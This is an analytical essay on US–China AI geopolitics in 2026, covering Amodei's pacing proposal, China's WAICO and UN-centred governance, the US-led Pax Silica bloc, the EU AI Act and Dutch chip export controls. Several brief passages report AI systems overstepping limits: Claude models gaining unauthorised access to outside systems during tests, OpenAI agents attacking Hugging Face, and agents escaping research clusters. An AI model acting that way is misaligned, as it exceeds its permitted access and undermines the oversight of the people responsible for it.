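Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the essay contradictory because Amodei admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation but also wants to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press how this looks from Beijing: if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that dialogue requires political trust first, and that China would like Washington to remove export controls and Entity List designations.

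Amodei answers that an American lead makes cooperation possible, because American labs can slow down only if they are well ahead and China has more reason to negotiate if it can't expect to win by racing. But he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

Xiang's objection is too strong. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the decades when they negotiated arms treaties with it. In 1963 the two superpowers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States had a far larger arsenal.

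The precedent Amodei prefers, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), is less helpful to his case. He offers it as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. Those talks opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union was close to matching the American force of long-range missiles, and a country can accept a freeze more easily when it isn't behind. The talks also dealt with weapons that satellites could count. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

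Evidence from 2026 suggests that modest cooperation can survive the chip controls. At the September summit, with the controls still in force, Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Each government benefits from knowing when an AI system has escaped control in the other country, even if it resents the other's trade policy. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would demand much more of China, because it might preserve the American lead.

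*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual agreement. But a threat gives a country a reason to agree only if agreeing removes the threat. In November, Amodei wrote that the United States should coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese labs would then be short of chips whether or not Beijing cooperated. In his June essay, he did propose offering chips to countries that joined the coalition, but on political conditions that the Communist Party would almost certainly reject.

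A mathematical model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points to another possible route. The New Indian Express describes it as a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Amodei fears the scenario labelled "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but a smaller supply of chips doesn't have that effect.

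If this is right, Washington should put more effort into convincing Beijing of the danger. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. But the side that is behind may have too few chips to speed up, however much it wants to.

Amodei's arguments may make Beijing harder to persuade. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a critic who faults him for overlooking the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and start an arms race. In June Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He was arguing that democracies should lead, but a Chinese general could read the comparison as an equally good reason for China to keep up.

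His reply to the Chinese objection is therefore convincing for small agreements that help both sides, such as the hotline or a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. But to get a joint speed limit, the agreement his plan needs most, Washington would probably have to offer China something it wants.

### What winning the race would settle

State media also criticised the idea of a race. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) argues that declaring a winner clearly wouldn't make shared risks disappear. Chen's criticism is aimed more at American politicians than at Amodei. Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety, and that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

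Chen's evidence came from American companies. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety framework. Both companies were ahead in AI, but Anthropic's lead hadn't kept its models under control. The argument is good for accidents, because a runaway botnet can spread across borders. It is much weaker for deliberate attacks, where it matters a great deal which government has the better models.

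The legal scholar Gilad Abiri developed a similar argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules in order to win. He argues that leads in AI don't last, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules often help companies innovate, and that unregulated AI gives a country's enemies better tools for disinformation and biological weapons. In his view, both countries end up less safe if each government removes its rules because the other might.

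Abiri's argument applies to Beijing as well as Washington, whereas the experts in Chen's article ask only the United States to change course. One of them, the analyst Ma Jihua, says that China is already developing and governing AI at the same time. Abiri's argument also applies more to Trump than to Amodei, who wants strict rules at home. But if Abiri is right that leads are short-lived, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months may never materialise, or may disappear before anyone can use it.

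LawAI, a legal research institute, takes a position almost opposite to Anthropic's. In a commentary, it argues that China and the United States would probably be better off if they obtained transformative AI at the same time, because that would preserve the balance of power. It proposes that they run the world's best AI lab together. Anthropic considers near-parity dangerous because close rivals cut corners. A joint lab might remove the pressure to cut corners, but each government would have to trust the other with its most valuable technology.

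Some Americans supported a more limited form of cooperation. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing. However, Trump and Beijing had both reacted badly to Amodei's proposal. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. Global Times portrayed the proposal as a plot to keep China from overtaking the United States.

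Trump and Beijing objected to different parts of the same essay. As NDTV points out, Trump agrees with Amodei that China mustn't catch up, although he has been more willing to sell it chips. He rejected the slowdown because it might lose America the lead. Beijing rejected the restrictions and barely discussed the slowdown. Neither Guo's remarks nor the Global Times text included an offer to slow Chinese labs down, even in exchange for Washington relaxing its controls. Beijing would have risked little by making such an offer, and Amodei and Washington would have had to say whether they valued a joint slowdown more than the lead.

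## China's alternative: United Nations rules and no exclusive blocs

China has made many proposals about who should govern AI, though it did not respond to Amodei with one about the pace of AI. Since October 2023 it has published two sets of principles and founded an international organisation, and Chinese diplomats often cite these when reporters ask about American policy.

### The principles

Xi announced the first set, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The World AI Conference in Shanghai released the second, a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, in July 2025. The plan describes AI as an "international public good" in the English text in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

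Under the Initiative, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Like the UN's right to development, this right doesn't by itself entitle a country to buy another's chips, but the Initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group that includes China, Russia and India, endorsed the equal right to develop and use AI in September 2025, according to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

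Sovereignty is just as prominent in China's position, which holds that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. A chatbot sold in Indonesia would follow Indonesian law on what it may say. The principle also counters long-arm jurisdiction, since an Indonesian data centre would answer to Indonesian authorities for how it uses its Nvidia chips, even if the US Commerce Department objected. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, called digital sovereignty and the right to development "key" to governing AI.

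Xi has promoted open source most of all, in his July 2026 keynote and again in a proposal to the BRICS summit in September. A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. It still needs chips to run the model, and its engineers can't learn how to train the next one from the weights alone. Open source also suits Chinese companies. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's report that their models accounted for more than half of global token use in February 2026. Open source fits less well with sovereignty, because governments have few ways to control how people use open-weight models.

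Chinese officials say capacity building will close the gap that open source leaves. The term covers help with data centres, laboratories and training for poorer countries.

China wants all this to happen mainly through the United Nations. Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto, so developing countries, which are the majority, can outvote the West. China counts itself as a developing country. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), an opinion article by two Russian scholars for China Daily, supports this approach, arguing that China widens participation in AI while Washington places advanced AI inside "alliance-based infrastructures".

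None of these principles is legally binding on anyone, including China. The Initiative is a statement of Chinese policy and the Action Plan is a conference document, so another country could not take China to court for breaking the principles.

### What WAICO's members have agreed to

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched the signing, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

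AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the 29, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which adds up to only 28. The missing country is Nicaragua, according to the full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from the technology pages of the car website Supercar Blondie. The rest of that list matches AsiaOne's count.

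Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters on 9 November that there were 38 founding members. He also said that WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South (developing countries), according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

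Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes are broad, such as bridging the "AI divide" and dealing with risks together. WAICO's tasks are somewhat more concrete. It is supposed to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members align their rules and technical standards, and encourage joint work on open source. It may deal only with civilian AI.

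A country that ratifies the agreement takes on few duties. It pays an annual contribution, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. It must give at least a year's notice before leaving, and it still owes its debts afterward. Magliveras mentions no duty to test a model before release, share chips or publish weights.

A Council of the members makes the decisions. It must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, the smallest valid meeting follows from

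29 × 2/3 ≈ 19.3,

so 20 members have to come. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs

20 × 2/3 ≈ 13.3,

which means 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which falls just short of two-thirds. The same sums for other sizes of membership are:

| Members | Smallest valid meeting | Votes needed there | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

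The row for three members matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that two countries could then meet and one of them could make a decision alone. This could happen only if the other abstained and the Council treated an abstention as not voting, as the General Assembly does.

These rules do not give China a veto. If all 38 members voted, China would need 12 others to vote with it to block a proposal. Its influence will come from having proposed WAICO, hosting the headquarters, acting as the treaty's official keeper and being the first to ratify. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. Chinese donors could therefore give China considerable influence by paying for most of the training programmes.

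Russia has also accepted the agreement, by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The article gives the same date for the agreement's entry into force but names no third country that has ratified it, so the date may apply only to the decree.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day issue binding principles without a new treaty. That would require its members' support, and governments that joined partly to protect their digital sovereignty seem unlikely to give it.

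### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished chips. By the following summer it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's article *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* for ORF America, a Washington think tank. In June, alongside a Pax Silica summit, 35 economies signed a looser statement called the AI Opportunity Partnership. Bean reports that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

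On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In the text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they promise to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, and to cooperate in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control". They also plan five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and AI security.

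The ten governments don't name China, but they probably had it in mind. They define sensitive technologies partly by what "hostile actors" could gain from them, such as a military advantage or economic leverage, as Tseng reported for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party.

More than half of Pax Silica's participants did not sign that day. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU had joined the coalition by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but none is among the ten signatories. The absence of the Netherlands matters most because ASML, which makes chip-making machines, is Dutch.

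The declaration is a political promise and has far less force than American law. Singapore signed it but was still subject to the licence requirement for advanced chips in the remote-access rule, which came out at about the same time.

### Beijing's three replies

The Foreign Ministry's criticism became more specific as the American groupings grew. On 5 June, in response to a general question about AI rivalry, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" and described the Initiative and the planned WAICO as efforts to build consensus, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). China is itself a major country, and its companies own most of the leading open-weight models, although they let others download them.

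On 19 August a reporter asked about a reported American plan to write to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Partnership and tell them that they couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives". WAICO, then a month old, was the obvious target. Spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed taking sides and "camp-based confrontation", and that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

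Lin had a good argument, because a government that signs a non-binding statement about the opportunities of AI has not obviously given up the right to join an organisation in Shanghai. Washington could reply that it doesn't want to discuss weak points in its supply chains with governments that also sit on a council with Russia and Iran. That worry is reasonable for the working groups planned in San Francisco but much weaker for the partnership. Lin's principle also protects countries that choose Washington. If India has the right to pick its partners, Beijing can object to American pressure on India but not to India's decision to sign.

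The day after the signing in San Francisco, Mao repeated that AI is a shared asset of humanity and objected to exclusive groupings and to drawing lines "along ideological differences". The wording is almost the same as in the 2023 Initiative, but it doesn't fit this coalition well, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies with little in common politically with Australia or Japan. Washington has grouped together governments willing to work with it, which is also very different from the coalition of democracies that Amodei wanted.

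The criticism that the group is "exclusive" is fairer. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry, was harsher than Mao. It called the group an "exclusive small circle" and accused it of blockading the AI supply chain.

When the coalition began, the State Department said that it was "not about isolating others", LatestLY reported. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of it, said at the Hudson Institute that America had to make its systems "the global default". He also accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". Other countries could accept both the State Department's description and Helberg's as long as they were free to buy from China too. The letter that Washington was reportedly planning would have restricted that freedom.

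### How countries vote at the United Nations

General Assembly votes are a useful check on both governments' claims to speak for other countries, because most UN members belong to neither WAICO nor Pax Silica.

In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. It passed without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In July 2024 China led a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That also passed without a vote, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The American text put more weight on human rights and the Chinese one on the gap between rich and poor countries, but most governments supported both.

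The Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. The consensus ended in February 2026, when members voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 experts chosen for the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

Washington was nearly alone on the UN's role. Its position had also changed more than any other country's, since it had led the first of these resolutions under Biden. But the result doesn't show that 117 countries support China's programme. About 70 members didn't take part. Many of America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, yet the European ones have stayed out of WAICO. These allies evidently want the UN to study AI and don't regard that as taking China's side.

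The panel also can't regulate anyone. It can assess evidence, but Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Global Dialogue held its first session in July 2026, and Magliveras complains that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. So far, making the UN the main forum has produced venues for discussion but no rules that would restrict Chinese or American labs.

### Rights and Chinese standards

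Wang mainly objects that China's framework is about states and contains little about the people who live in them. The Action Plan urges governments to protect privacy and data, but it doesn't mention freedom of expression or access to information. Sovereignty can make this worse because it protects Uganda's government from a foreign AI company without protecting a Ugandan journalist from that government.

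Wang cites a real example from Uganda. The China Media Project, a research group, found that a local-language chatbot built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3 model repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and toned down criticism of the Ugandan government. The second result is more worrying because Chinese censors presumably care little about Ugandan politics. A model trained to soften criticism of one government may also soften criticism of others. However, one chatbot is thin evidence for a global trend, and any developer who adapts a model can introduce their own bias.

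Some of Wang's other evidence is weaker. Wang criticises China for not signing the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, but China took no part in negotiating it, and countries in that position can join only by invitation. China did co-sponsor the American resolution of March 2024, which includes language on human rights. The resolution isn't binding, but other governments can quote its text to Beijing.

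Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute worry more about technical standards. In Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, they describe three ways for Chinese rules to spread:

- Chinese authorities reported filing 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet.
- China makes regional agreements, including joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia.
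- Chinese firms sell the equipment. They have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017.

They think the equipment matters most. A ministry that has bought Huawei servers and hired Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations simply because that is convenient. If those regulations include checks on the political content of training data, a Chinese company can sell its existing model there, but an American company has to build a version for that country, accept the censorship or leave.

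Their argument is plausible, but the figures are less alarming than they look. A proposal to a standards body may never become a standard, and Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether China's volume reflects quality. The $22 billion comes to roughly $200 million per country over about nine years, which is too little to build a national telecom network in many countries. Their concern is also largely with American sales. Helberg wants American systems to become the default everywhere, and a Kenyan official might wonder why American standards would help Kenya while Chinese ones would threaten it. The best answer is that the censorship matters more than which country the standards come from.

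### What developing countries get

The reply to these objections is that developing countries have had almost no say over AI and that China is offering them one. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" couldn't govern the technology and that every nation needed to take part in decisions about it. In WAICO's Council, Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's. No African or Latin American country signed the San Francisco Declaration.

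Wong and Fedasiuk partly agree. They fault Washington for treating international bodies as an obstacle and leaving China to write the proposals, and they want the United States to take part even if much of China's effort is for show.

A vote in WAICO still gives a member only limited influence. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, and the American labs are outside the organisation. Members may influence which training programmes WAICO funds and which standards it recommends, but they won't decide what OpenAI releases, and probably not what DeepSeek releases.

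The offer of a voice also does not answer Wang's objection, because the voice goes to governments, and people often need their rights protected from governments. A country's leaders could gain a fairer say in world politics and use it to defend censorship at home.

### Is WAICO a bloc?

On paper, WAICO doesn't meet China's own description of an exclusive bloc. Any state can join if the Council approves, and Magliveras reports no clause against joining rival groups. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States was unlikely to accept, since the Trump administration rejects international AI governance, but the invitation still suggests that WAICO wasn't designed to exclude it.

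WAICO is open to every state, but Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has no realistic way in because Beijing doesn't accept that it is a state. Taiwan does take part in Pax Silica.

In practice, none of WAICO's 37 publicly named signatories belongs to NATO or the G7 group of rich democracies. BRICS is divided. Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran signed up with China, while India and the United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco and are not among the 37.

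Some members also use WAICO to criticise Washington. At its first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official condemned "unilateral coercive measures" and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a strike that killed schoolchildren, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The speech went well beyond WAICO's civilian remit, but criticism from one member doesn't make the organisation a bloc. Iran also proposed a department of AI ethics.

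China's agreements outside WAICO are better evidence that it expects loyalty in return for cooperation. In the China–Africa action plan for 2025 to 2027, as Wang quotes it, both sides oppose "ideology-based bloc confrontation", and the African side promises to support China on its core interests and "major concerns". The WAICO articles that Magliveras describes contain no such promise.

WAICO is therefore best described as a Chinese-led organisation that most of the West has ignored. Pax Silica is closer to a bloc, because its core members have agreed to help keep certain technologies away from outsiders. Neither side has yet made its members choose between them. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO, and its president praised China's leadership at the launch, but the country had also joined Pax Silica by June. If Washington tells its partners to leave rival bodies, Kazakhstan will be one of the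 first countries that may have to leave WAICO.

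## Where European and other Western governments stand

Most Western governments have stayed out of WAICO, but they don't side with Washington on everything. The European Union regulates frontier developers by law, which the Trump administration refuses to do. Britain has no such law, but a government institute there tests frontier models. The Netherlands restricts sales of chip-making machines to China but is lobbying against an American bill that would restrict them further.

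### Who signed in Paris

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement calling for open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI. The signatories included China, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and Australia, but not the United States or Britain.

Signatures are weak evidence of where governments stand on regulation, because the statement was not binding and few governments would object to inclusive AI. It contained little about the dangers of frontier models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. A British government spokesperson said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States probably objected for nearly the opposite reason, since Vice President JD Vance used his speech to criticise European rules for burdening American companies.

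Vance also warned the Europeans against working with authoritarian governments on AI. He said such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wanted to infiltrate and seize the nation's information infrastructure. He didn't name China, but the Slovak business magazine Trend reports that the remark was apparently aimed at it. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China attached great importance to AI security and opposed drawing lines by ideology, stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology.

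That reply didn't address Vance's main claim, about what suppliers do once they are inside a country's networks. The ministry could have made the stronger point that a government running an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers needn't send any data to China. The model may still favour Beijing's views, as the Ugandan chatbot did, but that is a different problem from infiltration.

Some of the governments that signed alongside China shared Vance's worry. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices a week before the summit.

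### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Every such company must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

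Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, and 10 trillion tokens of text, a model reaches that threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ weights,

or about 170 billion. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, so it covers models some way behind the frontier. It is also low enough that a Chinese company could reach it without troubling the US Commerce Department. At the peak speed of the chips it may use in one foreign data centre before the remote-access rule applies, 10²⁵ operations would take about 77 days.

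A low threshold is easier to justify in Europe because crossing it has milder consequences. The developer has to test the model and report on it, whereas the Diffusion Rule could have stopped the weights from leaving the United States.

Even so, the threshold can miss important models. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, but only about 37 billion of them work on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

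6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

a third of the threshold. Distillation makes the problem worse, because it saves compute. The law allows for this to some extent. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops.

Once a model is in the systemic-risk group, its developer must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. Developers of open-weight models in this group have the same duties. Arab48, an Arabic news site, explains that open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

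The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers that developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Amodei wants American law to cover many of the same dangers. But he wants a government to be able to block a model that fails its tests, while the EU doesn't require approval before release. The Commission can order changes or impose fines afterwards.

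### The code of practice and the 2026 changes

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews (2025), Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the law.

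No major Chinese lab appears on the European Commission's list of the code's signatories. The law still applies to Chinese labs, as it does to Meta. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it meets the same requirements.

In July 2026 the EU relaxed other parts of the act through the AI Omnibus, which gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on 2 August, as scheduled. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Those models include the original versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

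A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. These requests for information aren't findings that anyone broke the law. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

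It is too early to say whether the EU will enforce the law firmly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. An association of small European technology firms complained that Europe had responded with "silence" to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that month. The Commission could not yet have fined anyone, but it could have made a public statement about the attack.

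The law's definition of a general-purpose model also has a gap, because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab's most capable system may be one that only its own staff can use, and an agent can escape from a research cluster as easily as from a commercial product. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but that is easier to accept for a model that a company eventually releases than for one it never sells.

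On the principle of regulation, the EU is closer to Beijing than to Washington. Like the EU, China has binding AI rules. Its rules for public generative AI services have been in force since August 2023, though they focus much more on political content. European regulation annoys the Trump administration. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law separate from the EU's AI rules, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports.

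### Britain's testing institute and Japan's mild law

In a March 2023 white paper, Britain proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, apply five general principles to AI in their own fields. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no general AI law.

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body whose technical staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Labs give the institute access voluntarily, often before release. The arrangement is quick, and a lab may be more open with researchers than with an authority that can fine it. But a lab can refuse, and the institute can't keep a dangerous model off the market. When the institute tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it didn't need Moonshot's cooperation because the weights were public.

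Britain founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Britain invited China despite objections at home, and China signed the summit's declaration with the United States and the EU. The next day a smaller group of countries, without China, discussed how governments would test models before release. British ministers evidently thought they could discuss shared risks with Beijing without including it in the detailed security work.

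Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This brought Britain's language on AI closer to Washington's, although the institute had worked on national security from the start.

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes AI research and use and asks companies to cooperate with the government. Unlike the EU's law, it imposes no fines on companies that don't comply. Japan's controls on chip-making equipment are considerably stricter than its AI law.

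### The Dutch machines

European governments have done most to help the United States hold China back in chip-making equipment. ASML's lithography machines use light to print the pattern of a chip onto silicon. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has about a fourteenth the wavelength of the light in its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and can print finer features. A chipmaker with only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made processors for Huawei this way.

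ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch government licensed it to do so in 2018 but didn't renew the licence after American lobbying. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington on further controls. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch did the same for the more advanced DUV machines in September, though neither country's rules named China.

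American pressure clearly mattered, but the Dutch also had their own reasons for export controls. In a letter to parliament in March 2023, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said that the controls should keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Beijing objects to the last aim when Americans admit to it. In April 2023, the Dutch intelligence service named China the greatest threat to the Netherlands' economic security.

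The MATCH Act, which the Netherlands is lobbying against, would go much further. It would give the Dutch and the Japanese 150 days to match American restrictions before the Commerce Department had to impose its own. The bill covers more DUV machines, and its limits on servicing may hurt Chinese factories sooner than a ban on new machines, because lithography machines need regular maintenance.

ASML has a lot to lose. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 33 per cent. Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* cites the company's annual report for 2025, which gives 29.1 per cent of all sales, or €9.52 billion. The higher figure probably leaves out servicing and counts only machines.

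These sales are also the best argument for the bill. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič says that Europe's export controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". That may be true of the goods Europe controls, but ASML legally did nearly €10 billion of business with China in one year. The legality of those sales is unlikely to reassure an American senator who thinks the machines help Huawei make AI chips.

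The Dutch respond that stricter controls could backfire. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. Dassen isn't neutral, since ASML would lose sales under the bill, but a Chinese chipmaker that can buy and repair ASML machines does have less reason to put up with a worse Chinese one.

### European complaints that sound like China's

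In late 2026, European leaders criticised the MATCH Act in language close to Beijing's. Stanciuc reports that a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected to "unilateral and extra-jurisdictional measures", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron, appearing with him in Paris, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under "economic pressure", though he didn't mention the United States. Two weeks earlier, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun had accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" over the remote-access rule.

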